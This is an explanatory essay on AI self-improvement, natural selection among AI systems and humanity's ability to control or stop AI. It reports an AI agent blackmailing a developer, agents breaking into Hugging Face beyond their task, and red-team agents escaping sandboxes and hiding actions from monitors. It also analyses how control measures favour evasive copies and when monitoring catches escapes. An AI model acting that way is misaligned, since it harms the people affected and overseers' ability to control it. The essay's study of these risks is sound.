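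Cunningham and colleagues try to connect such figures to the condition for acceleration. From Epoch AI's data they calculate that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index requires roughly 15 per cent better software. With r at 1, the loop therefore sustains itself if a one-point gain makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They compare this threshold with the progress from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Surveyed Anthropic engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. If nearly all of that gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent, because 1.09^16 is about 4. Meeting the threshold at every point would have required a more than ninefold gain.

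The fourfold figure is probably too high, which biases this calculation towards finding that self-improvement has taken off. With a twofold gain, each point would have added only about 4 per cent. But these are averages, and the gain per point could have risen recently. If the first ten points had made researchers 1.5 times as productive and the last six had raised that to four times, each of the last six would have added about 18 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect has been growing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

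Their threshold also depends on r. If r is 2.1, as the highest estimate of software progress implies, each point would need to add only about 7 per cent, and the fourfold figure would meet the threshold. If r is 0.8, each point would need to add about 19 per cent. The 2026 evidence suggests that AI is speeding up AI research, but that the loop is probably still too weak to accelerate without more hardware or people. Better data on r could change this conclusion.

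Forecasters disagree widely too. In a 2025 METR pilot study, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more hardware, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting contests) gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts can all be reasonable, because AI could do all the research and still run into diminishing returns.

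### Why evolution gives no estimate of r

Estimating r from evolution requires a counterpart to research effort. The closest is the number of mutations exposed to selection, which depends on population size, mutation rate and time. Greater intelligence did not give apes more mutations or better ones, so the feedback that the equation describes was missing, apart from indirect effects such as larger populations and stronger selection on brains.

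Püschel and colleagues found that brain growth did speed up, but this doesn't reveal r either, because selection for intelligence may have become stronger and brain volume is a poor measure of ability. Even perfect records would show only how hard improvements were for blind variation to find, and how much easier they would be for an engineer varies from one improvement to another. One that needs two changes at once can take a population of large animals millions of generations and an engineer an afternoon, while one that needs enormous numbers of trials may be hard for both.

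Human research is a better comparison because people use their discoveries to make further discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors in which steady progress required ever more research effort. But the returns to research differ between fields, so we can't infer the returns for AI software from those studies. To narrow the estimate, Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how much computation they use to train new models and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and agents. They also want to know what share of technical advances comes from AI systems.

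## Whether natural selection will shape AI systems

Even if engineers plan every change to an AI system, they don't control which systems become common. Customers and rival companies also influence this, so AI systems might acquire traits that nobody wanted.

In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world". Many such predictions relied on the mistaken idea that evolution always leads towards greater intelligence, as the philosophers Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?*, but the modern argument does not depend on it.

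### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin argued that natural selection requires only variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success. None of these is limited to living things. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will meet all three conditions.

AI systems already vary, because an army, a bank and a student want different things from them. Hendrycks expects this variation to continue, since he thinks many systems will improve at the same time. If a single system suddenly pulled far ahead, selection would have little variation to act on. His argument therefore applies better to a gradual takeoff than to a very abrupt one.

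AI systems also inherit traits, because developers adjust earlier models, reuse their designs and training data, and imitate successful rivals. Hendrycks calls this "retention" because new systems only have to resemble earlier ones, not copy them exactly. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that natural selection doesn't need reproduction, contrary to what biologists usually assume.

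The remaining condition, differences in success, holds whenever people adopt one system more widely than another. AI systems therefore satisfy Lewontin's definition, but so do web browsers, which Hendrycks uses as an example. Chrome spread, Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft later built a browser on the same technology as Chrome. Browsers got faster and gained tabs, but they did not start resisting deletion. When Lewontin's conditions hold, some traits will spread, but we have to look at what people and circumstances favor to find out which.

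### Competition and selfish behaviour

Hendrycks expects competition to reward the wrong traits. In his scenario, companies hand more decisions to AI agents because agents are cheaper and faster than employees. After months without a serious mistake, managers stop checking the agents' work and start giving them broad goals, access to bank accounts and control over other agents. If one company tells its agents never to break the law and another tells them only not to get caught, the second company's agents can do everything the first's can, plus some things that are profitable but illegal. Those agents will tend to do better, and other companies will copy them.

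He makes a similar argument about switching agents off. An agent that has become essential to daily operations will probably stay in use longer than one that is easy to remove. An agent that only seems useful can also spread, because people reward answers they believe to be right. This can happen without any developer wanting it, and careful developers can't prevent it on their own if others sell less scrupulous agents.

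The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, describes how a trait's average changes from one generation to the next:

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/W + E(w·d)/W

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, w is the number of copies it leaves, W is the average of w, and d is the difference in the trait between the copies and the original. The first term measures selection through the covariance between the trait and the number of copies. The second averages the changes during copying.

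Suppose 20 of 100 agents will break the law when they expect to get away with it. Companies make an average of 1.2 copies of each of these and one copy of each law-abiding agent, then retire the originals. The share of law-breakers rises from 20 per cent to 23.1 per cent in one generation and exceeds 99 per cent after 33. If developers find and retrain a tenth of the law-breaking copies in each generation, the share still rises, but only to 20.8 per cent in the first generation. If they retrain a fifth, it falls to 18.5 per cent. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, but whether law-breaking spreads depends on whether developers correct it faster than the market rewards it.

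Hendrycks's main evidence about where the market is heading is that AI has become harder to understand. Programmers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its successors taught themselves to play, and language models acquired abilities that surprised their own developers. This shows developers giving up transparency for performance, but it is weaker evidence that they will accept deceit or power-seeking, which can drive customers away.

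Hendrycks also defines selfishness broadly, as behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it to. Male lions know nothing about genetics, but they often kill cubs fathered by other males, which lets them mate with the mother sooner. But Hendrycks also says that an AI often behaves selfishly when it leaves a person jobless. By that standard, a tractor that replaced farmhands was selfish too. Natural selection could therefore favour selfish AI in this sense without producing a system that tries to take control.

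### Selection by breeders

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions of variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. They object that Hendrycks begins with a definition of natural selection broad enough to include dog breeding, which also meets these conditions, and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection in the wild. Self-preservation and greed for resources help almost any wild animal. But people have bred many dogs for meekness and obedience, and often kill a dog that attacks someone or stop it from breeding.

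Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich think today's AI systems are thoroughly domesticated. People decided which models to build, release and withdraw. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself with small changes and competing against other models in the wild.

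A domesticated animal or AI system can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could develop AI systems to kill. The domestication argument is only that AI systems will have the traits their developers select for, and that most developers have no use for a system that wants to dominate them.

A sufficiently intelligent system might work out which traits its breeders want and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would need selfish aims before it had a reason to hide them, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They are right about the origin of selfishness, but selection can also spread a trait that arose by accident in training. If developers retrain the law-breaking agents they catch, the law-breaking agents that remain will tend to be good at hiding what they do. Boudry and Friederich say that a Darwinian build-up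 of selfishness would need many generations of slightly more selfish systems without developers noticing and responding, and they see no compelling reason to expect that. They don't rule out that deceptive AI could cause a catastrophe without evolution.

### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2009) argued that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. His "Darwinian spaces" framework places each population along several dimensions. A clear case is an animal population with many small inherited differences that affect how many offspring each animal leaves. Empires are marginal cases because they grow at different rates but don't have offspring in any clear sense. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they copy themselves without varying.

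Boudry and Friederich use the framework to compare AI with clear biological cases. The table follows their comparison, except that the entry on reasons for success in AI draws on Hendrycks's account of Internet Explorer.

| Dimension | Clear Darwinian case | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Frequent small changes, made without foresight | Mostly changes that developers choose, some of them very large |
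| Accuracy of copying | High, but with some errors | Almost perfect for computer files |
| Inheritance | From parents | Also from rivals, through published research and imitation |
| Reason for success | The individual's own traits | Partly the maker's market power, as when Microsoft supplied Internet Explorer with Windows |
| Control of selection | Nobody directs it | Developers, customers and regulators |

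Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference between AI development and natural selection is that intelligent designers direct AI development. This is convincing for predicting traits, since a breeder who wants calm dogs will usually get calmer dogs. Their argument that natural selection "loses traction" when innovations pass between lineages is weaker. Gene swapping helps bacteria evolve antibiotic resistance, so a less typically Darwinian process can still produce something that people struggle to control.

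### What exact copying does to selection

Selection needs accurate copying. If a variant leaves 10 per cent more copies than its rivals but only 85 per cent of those copies keep the useful trait, the number of useful copies falls by 6.5 per cent each generation. Software can easily be copied accurately enough to avoid this problem.

Copying an AI model produces almost no variation for natural selection to act on, even across a few million copies. A model that takes up 200 gigabytes contains 1.6 trillion bits. Even if copying changed one bit in every ten billion, each copy would have only 160 wrong bits, and ordinary software can detect such errors and send the data again. So if a developer manages to train an obedient model, copying alone won't make it gradually less obedient.

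Exact copying introduces no accidental changes, so variation among AI systems has to come from elsewhere. Two copies can have identical weights but different instructions, memories or tools, and people can retrain each copy for a different job. If one of these changes helps a system spread, exact copying preserves all of it, whereas an animal passes on only half of its genes to each offspring. An escaped program that could only copy itself would be like an ordinary computer worm, but one that could also rewrite its own instructions could adapt.

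### Whether markets breed for safety

Breeders don't always get what they want, especially when thousands of them compete. Boudry and Friederich look at other dangerous technologies developed by competing companies. Flying became much safer, partly because of regulation and better engineering, and partly because passengers avoid airlines whose planes crash. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over several decades, although early critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

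These cases show that competition does not have to make a technology more dangerous. But an airline's customers could die in a crash, so they have a strong reason to care about safety. If an AI agent deceives a regulator or a competitor's customers, its owner may profit while other people are harmed. The agent that breaks the law without getting caught is an example. Liability laws can change the owner's incentives, but only if someone finds out what the agent did.

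Boudry and Friederich discuss two further differences between AI and reactors. AI has many more uses, so regulators can't concentrate on a few known kinds of failure. Engineers also understand reactors much better than neural networks. On the second difference, Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing anything about DNA. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous, but it remained under human direction.

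### Evolvable AI

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about evolvable AI in the journal *PNAS*. The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* gives their definition as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control.

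Both kinds already exist on computers. Programmers have used breeder selection since the 1960s in genetic algorithms, which repeatedly vary a set of candidate solutions and keep the best. The ecosystem kind occurred in Tierra, an experiment in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time inside a sealed computer environment. Boudry recounts in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that parasites evolved that exploited other programs, and then programs evolved that exploited the parasites. Nobody had programmed the parasites to want anything, and they were far simpler than a language model.

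Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think evolving AI could become dangerous well before it matches human intelligence. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, their example is the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without having a brain. They also argue that AI could evolve faster than living things because an AI system can pass on whatever it has learned, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit their parent's strong arms. *Instrumental succession* describes the training of language models in similar terms, since the habits people have acquired in writing become part of the model. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, a language model might also predict which functions it needs to survive and then find code that provides them, instead of waiting for useful accidents.

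Their most original point is that any control measure that removes most copies, but not all, favours the copies that can evade it. Suppose people regularly search for unauthorised copies, which multiply again between searches. Each search deletes 99 per cent of ordinary copies but only half of a rare evasive kind, so it multiplies the ratio of evasive to ordinary copies by 50. If the evasive kind starts at one in a million, it is in the majority after four searches. If each search instead deletes half of the ordinary copies and a quarter of the evasive ones, the evasive kind takes 35 searches to reach a majority.

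Stronger control lets evasive variants take over faster, but it also keeps the population small, which leaves fewer chances for them to appear. People therefore still have reason to search thoroughly. If one copy in a million is evasive, a population of 1,000 has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing one. Control is therefore much more likely to succeed before a population has grown large. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want all reproduction of AI systems to be under central human control.

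They also think the comparison with domestic animals is too reassuring. Farmers bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, which don't make an animal harder to control, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, which may make them harder to control. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so it has no opportunity to escape or gather resources. Chess programs show that skill alone doesn't create a wish to dominate, but they are weak evidence of how an agent that can use the internet and spend money would behave.

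Another objection is that AI has no single breeder. Anyone can modify a model whose weights are public, and some people will select for addictive conversation or the ability to get past security filters. Boudry answers that medieval farmers didn't coordinate either, and that many breeders with different tastes are less likely to converge on one kind of dangerous AI. If criminals breed harmful systems, he says, the harm still comes from human intentions. This matters for policy because the law can punish a breeder but not an ecosystem. His argument would be less comforting if criminals most wanted systems that could evade control.

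### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry made a shorter version of these objections in a letter to *PNAS*, arguing that the danger was not as close as the April paper suggested. Even in experiments such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, where agents rewrite their own code, people set the tests and decide which systems survive. He agrees that selection in the wild would be dangerous and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

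Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding by humans can go wrong, because breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour. Behavioural tests can easily miss rare failures. A system that passes all 10,000 tests could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence. At a million tasks a day, that would be about 300 failures a day. That might be tolerable for ordinary errors, but even one catastrophic failure could be too many.

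They add that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments without explicit instructions. They acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution, but say it makes an ecosystem scenario possible. Given the stakes, they think governments should plan for the worst outcome that experts consider plausible.

In a further response, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that caution can also do harm. He cites opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of coal and other deadly fuels, and several countries' decision to suspend a Covid vaccine that prevented more blood clots than it caused. He accepts that irreversible catastrophes may deserve a stricter rule. The two sides are therefore closer on policy than their tone suggests, and they disagree mainly about how likely the catastrophe is.

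They also disagree about what would happen if some AI systems did go feral. Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which domesticated AI systems would help hunt the feral ones. He argues that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts and that predators rarely kill all their prey. The brown tree snake and the settlers of New Zealand are exceptions, because both had other food and so could keep hunting as their prey disappeared. Boudry acknowledges that humans drove large animals extinct, but says those animals had no intelligent allies. His forecast therefore depends on the domesticated systems being reliable and at least roughly as capable as the feral ones.

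Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, tried to make the dispute easier to settle. They accept the distinction between breeder and ecosystem selection but say regulators can't enforce it until they can tell when a system has crossed from one to the other. They propose checking five properties:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances without help
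- whether its instructions, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next
- whether it has ways of varying them, such as rewriting its own code
- whether rewards, popularity or success at evasion determine which versions survive
- whether it can act on its surroundings, for example through a web browser or rented computers

Developers would also keep lineage records of each system's instructions, memories and modifications. Systems could not rent computing power or deploy themselves without supervision, and they would have to pass shutdown tests before release.

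Checking for each of the five properties separately is more useful than asking whether AI evolution has begun, because a system can have four of them and lack the fifth. A coding agent may well keep notes, edit its own tools, use the internet and be kept or discarded based on its test scores, while people still start every copy. However, most of the proposed thresholds prohibit something rather than measure it. Regulators could measure, for example, the average number of lasting copies that each copy makes without human help. An escaped lineage would eventually die out if this number were below one and could grow if it were above one.

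### Whether a drive to dominate has to evolve

The argument so far rests on the assumption that dangerous drives would come from selection. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun (2019) used the same assumption to argue that AI is safe. As Boudry and Friederich summarise their argument, people want power because they evolved by natural selection, and machines that did not evolve this way have no reason to want it.

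The rival view is that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to survive and gain resources. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because agents with different final goals converge on the same means. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro concluded that AI systems would have a strong drive towards self-preservation "unless they are explicitly constructed otherwise".

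Self-preservation might be common among possible goals because an agent that stays on can often choose among more outcomes. In a simple case, an agent can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its favourite outcome is equally likely to be any of the four, there is a 75 per cent chance that it will prefer to stay on. With 99 other outcomes instead of three, the chance is 99 per cent. Alex Turner and colleagues (2021) proved more general results of this kind. But developers don't choose goals at random, and they can train a system to accept being switched off, so the calculation doesn't show how common self-preservation is among the goals that training produces.

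In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry says that instrumental convergence relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. In his view, a computer program's "goal" is a narrow target specific to one context, while an animal's goals belong to a lasting self that it tries to protect. A language model does nothing until someone gives it a task. He argues that even its apparent deceptions are imitation, because its training data includes a great deal about deceitful people and rogue machines. A chatbot's survival does not depend on fooling users, whereas a moth's false eyespots benefit its genes.

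Müller and colleagues cite a March 2026 report of an AI agent blackmailing a developer. Boudry's explanation could cover that case, since blackmail is common in fiction. It fits less well with the July break-in at Hugging Face, which a reader of Boudry's essay raised as a counterexample. METR judged that OpenAI's agents were mainly trying to learn how their test's scoring program worked. They seem to have broken in as a means to that goal, which didn't require them to have evolved selfishness through natural selection. But the agents were taking a test of hacking ability, so the incident doesn't show that an agent given a task unrelated to hacking would do the same, or that any of these agents valued its own survival.

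The evidence so far counts against the claim that power-seeking behaviour requires an evolutionary past, but it gives little support to the claim that every capable agent will have a lasting drive to dominate. The imitation theory is also less reassuring than it might seem, because models that learn from the writing of a species that evolved to compete could acquire some of its habits without evolving themselves. Boudry himself accepts that deception can be worrying even if it is imitated, and blackmail does its target much the same harm whether or not the blackmailer means it.

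### Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

Selection might also merge humans and AI, a possibility the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg considered in 2025. There is precedent in the cells of animals and plants, which descend from microbes that once lived separately and now reproduce as a unit. Biologists call this a major transition in individuality, because selection begins to act on the combination and its parts lose much of their independence.

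*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes three ways AI could become involved in human evolution. Large AI systems might persist without reproducing and change the conditions under which people live and have children. Self-replicating AI lineages might form partnerships with people, as the ancient microbes did with each other. Or parents might pass AI systems on to their children as part of their upbringing. In a version of this that Rainey explored earlier, in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, parents' AI devices would pass their contents to their children's devices. Only the second and third ways could create a new evolutionary individual, because humans and AI would then have to reproduce as a combination.

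Natural selection is unlikely to act on human–AI combinations given how people use AI now. Millions of people use the same few models, so families differ little in their AI, and people often switch to newer products. If each child had a 50 per cent chance of keeping the family's AI and otherwise took whatever was popular, only about 3 per cent of family lines would still have the original after five generations. Selection would be very weak unless families kept their systems for much longer.

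Rainey also describes cases where something arises within a lineage but doesn't merge with it. Some cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish have become contagious. They began as an animal's own cells, escaped the controls that normally limit cell growth, and now evolve as separate, parasitic lineages. AI likewise comes from within human society, but that would not guarantee that its interests match those of humans. Even a successful merger might leave one partner in control. The microbes that became mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, have survived for well over a billion years, but they have lost most of their genes and can no longer live on their own.

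## Humans build, train and supply the newcomer

The moa and the Neanderthals did not create their rivals, choose the rivals' traits or feed them, and had no say in whether they arrived. As far as anyone can tell, they did not foresee the danger either. People design and train AI systems, own the chips and power stations that run them, and can refuse to release a finished model. They also had early warning of the danger, which Turing raised in 1951, some seventy years before any company had a model that might have warranted a pause.

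### How much people control

Humans became clever and numerous without help or food from gorillas. AI systems have so far become more capable and numerous only because people spend money on them. If each past displacement of one species by another happened partly because the incumbents were helpless, that cause is missing here, and even a very capable AI system might never get the chance to take control.

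In the competition equations, a newcomer can grow when rare only if its carrying capacity is high enough. The environment determined that capacity for the brown tree snake. For AI, it is the number of copies that the available chips and electricity can run. People are in a strong position because they decide how many chips to make, so they could keep AI's carrying capacity below the threshold for growth or reduce it later. Chips also wear out. If a tenth of them failed each year and nobody replaced them, only about a third would be left after ten years.

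Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether its developers are willing or required to hold it back. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, quotes his view that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

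The four powers are not equally secure. People own the hardware outright, but they have much less control over traits, because developers select systems by behaviour and can get a trait they did not want. Control over supply matters most if that selection goes wrong, but using it requires people to notice the problem, agree to act and still be able to act.

### The off switch

Bostrom's best-known reply is that a capable AI would stop people from switching it off. In a 2015 talk that AI Impacts quotes, he said that chimpanzees and Neanderthals "certainly had reasons" to switch humanity off. He mimed choking to show that humans do have an off switch, but argued that it was never used because humans can anticipate threats and plan around them. A superintelligent agent, he said, would be much better at this than we are.

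The half about chimpanzees is weak. Chimpanzees never recognised humans as a threat to their future, could attack only a few people at a time, and supplied nothing that humans needed, whereas a data centre stops when its operator cuts the power. Neanderthals are a slightly better example, because several early groups of modern humans vanished from Europe, but nobody knows whether Neanderthals contributed to this.

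The other half of the argument doesn't rely on animal analogies. A system that expected people to switch it off might behave well during tests, copy its weights to computers elsewhere, or make itself so useful that people would be unwilling to switch it off. People may well understand these strategies in general, as Vinding expects, but still fail to notice when a system uses one.

Monitoring is more promising against long schemes, in which every step must stay hidden, than against quick escapes, where one success might be enough. Suppose monitors notice 99 per cent of escape attempts, each independently of the others. Over a hundred attempts, there is a 63 per cent chance that they miss at least one, which could leave a copy on an outside computer. But a takeover plan that needs a hundred hidden steps, each with a 5 per cent chance of discovery, stays secret less than 1 per cent of the time.

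After one of its research models gained limited internet access in September 2026, OpenAI tested its defences by setting teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

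Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs.

These agents were following instructions to escape, so the exercise is little evidence of what they would do unprompted. OpenAI could still turn everything off, and did, but it was less able to tell when it needed to. By October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, much of which it had found only by reviewing its records after the July break-in at Hugging Face.

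### The pauses of 2026

AI companies stopped parts of their work several times in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves announced their August pauses, and Reuters reported a shelved release in September.

| When | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models before deployment | Two weeks |
| August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
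| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, and most use of them with tools | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It dropped the planned October date |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model | At least six weeks, until January |

In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood in August to a yellow flag in motor racing, which signals drivers to slow down and stop overtaking. But the companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

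Humans have held back a newcomer they built, which no displaced species ever did. The clearest example is GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests it did not reliably stay within the limits that people had set for it, and OpenAI kept it from the public before it could do any harm there. Developers can evidently stop a release despite competition.

The pauses were also brief. OpenAI's two training pauses total 25 days, about 7 per cent of a year. OpenAI stopped after its agents had got out, but Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's November delay.

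Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no outsider can verify that delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The company also kept selling new models, including two released on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. But Anthropic had listed the delay as a business risk in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would have legal consequences. Even Tech Trenches, though scornful of the whole exercise, believes that something was delayed.

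A company that pauses loses part of its lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week pause would use up half of a three-month lead. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 89 days, a rival that works through those six weeks extends the length of tasks its systems can handle by about 40 per cent.

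The claim that humans can stop also assumes that humanity acts as one agent. If each of five developers would independently hold back a dangerous model 90 per cent of the time, the chance that all five do so is 59 per cent. With ten developers, it is 35 per cent. The Spanish conquerors found allies in divided societies, and a company that refuses to stop could similarly help AI systems while pursuing ordinary commercial aims.

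Governments could make it easier for companies to stop by requiring all of them to stop at once. Siegler mentions a White House plan to vet the most advanced models before wide release. But President Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News, and the Associated Press reported that he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

Since then the companies have themselves asked for limits. Lotz reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it to improve later ones. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and these limits would change over time.

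None of these proposals would halt AI development entirely. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants companies to pause research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that they are serious about an international agreement.

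Both men accept that people have the physical means to stop. They disagree about whether rivals would stop too and how much time safety requires. For now the main obstacle to stopping is other people, so the means could go unused even if no AI system outwits anyone. The pauses of 2026 lasted days or weeks and left each company's position roughly intact, so they are poor evidence about a pause of several years.

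### The working horse

Incumbents can also lose their place to a newcomer that means them no harm. Matthew Lowenstein, a historian at the Hoover Institution, argues this from the history of horses, which he described in an interview about his working paper on their obsolescence. In his comparison, horses stand for people and people stand for AI.

People had domesticated horses by about 3500 BC, and perhaps much earlier. For three or four thousand years, people used horses mostly in war. Between about AD 1000 and the industrial revolution, horses became the main draught animals on farms as well. Demand for them grew with the human economy, and forecasts that they would no longer be needed kept proving wrong. *Learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on the website LessWrong, reports that a railway cut the daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in early 1830 to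 one by 1833. But horses were still needed to carry goods and passengers to and from the stations, and the number working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

Engines were different because they eventually did almost every job that horses did. The United States had more than 25 million horses, ponies and donkeys in 1920 and about 3 million in 1970. The decline started slowly. Early tractors could plough, but they could not work among growing crops until a general-purpose model appeared in 1924. Even in 1940, most American farms had horses or mules but no tractor. The horse population was 70 per cent below its peak by 1950 and 85 per cent below by 1960.

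Tractors could replace horses without farmers disliking the animals. Many farmers kept their old animals after buying a tractor. In 1940, federally inspected slaughterhouses took only about 6 per cent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms.

Lowenstein's explanation is that people had to give up too much to keep horses. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, calculate that the cropland used to feed horses and mules peaked at about 93 million acres in 1915. Draught animals consumed the output of more than a quarter of harvested cropland between 1880 and 1920. People were fond of horses, but that did not persuade them to keep using so much land for feed. Lowenstein expects an AI with its own goals to have the same incentive to put the resources that people need to other uses.

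Economists often answer that workers always keep a comparative advantage in some task, meaning one where they trail the machine by less than they do in others. The LessWrong essay shows why this did not save the horse. Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). A tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles, and the farmer has 3 acres to plough. If the horse ploughs one of them, the tractor has time to haul an extra 10 ton-miles. At 10 cents per ton-mile, the horse is worth a dollar a day. If it costs $1.20 a day to keep, the farmer is better off without it, even though it still has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

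Tractors reduced the demand for horse feed, and the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, which made horses cheaper to keep. Their other costs, such as shelter and the farmer's time, apparently did not fall enough to keep them in use. The essay's author concedes in the comments that AI could cut the cost of living much more broadly than tractors cut the cost of a horse, which weakens the analogy.

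The economist Wassily Leontief warned in 1966 that machines might replace workers as they had replaced horses. American unemployment passed 10 per cent in 1982 and then fell, and most economists now dismiss the comparison. But an observer in 1900 could have dismissed the same warning about horses, because seventy years of railways had not made them redundant. Past machines have replaced people in some tasks and created others, but nobody can tell from that record what a machine able to do nearly all tasks would do.

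### Property and votes

Horses owned no property and had no vote, so when a tractor made a farm more productive, the farmer kept the gain. People, however, own land and shares, and they elect the governments that set taxes. If AI made the economy ten times as large and wages disappeared, a 10 per cent tax would give people as much as the whole economy produces today. People could therefore lose their economic usefulness without being displaced.

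This protection has weak points. Many people own very little, and Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* predicts that those who control AI will profit while others become unemployed and poor. Property and votes also protect people only if courts and police enforce them. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues that an agent with a decisive advantage can make formal checks irrelevant in practice. That is true almost by definition, and it leaves open how an AI system would get such an advantage while people own its hardware.

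Affection is a poorer safeguard than ownership. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that people keep the remaining horses because they like them. People would keep fewer if they could buy artificial horses that were cheaper and more fun to ride. If the human population fell by the same proportion as the horse population has, it would be the worst event in history, even if the survivors led comfortable lives.

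Countries that spend generously on their people could also fall behind their competitors. Scientific American describes two hypothetical countries run by AI, in which people no longer contribute to the economy. One spends lavishly on its people, while the other invests more in technology and grows stronger. Suppose a country that reinvests everything doubles its output each year, and one that spends a fifth of the proceeds on its people grows by 80 per cent. If they start at the same size, the first is ten times as large as the second after 22 years. If they grew by 10 and 8 per cent a year instead, the same gap would take about 125 years to develop.

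The example assumes that the cost of looking after people grows with the economy. If people wanted only what they have now, in an economy 1,000 times as large they would need 0.1 per cent of output, and the disadvantage would almost vanish. Land is a harder problem because it does not grow with output. Pasture became too valuable to keep for horses, and farmland could become too valuable for growing food if it can hold data centres or solar panels. Scientific American offers the hope that machines, which do not need oxygen or food, might find what they need elsewhere in the solar system.

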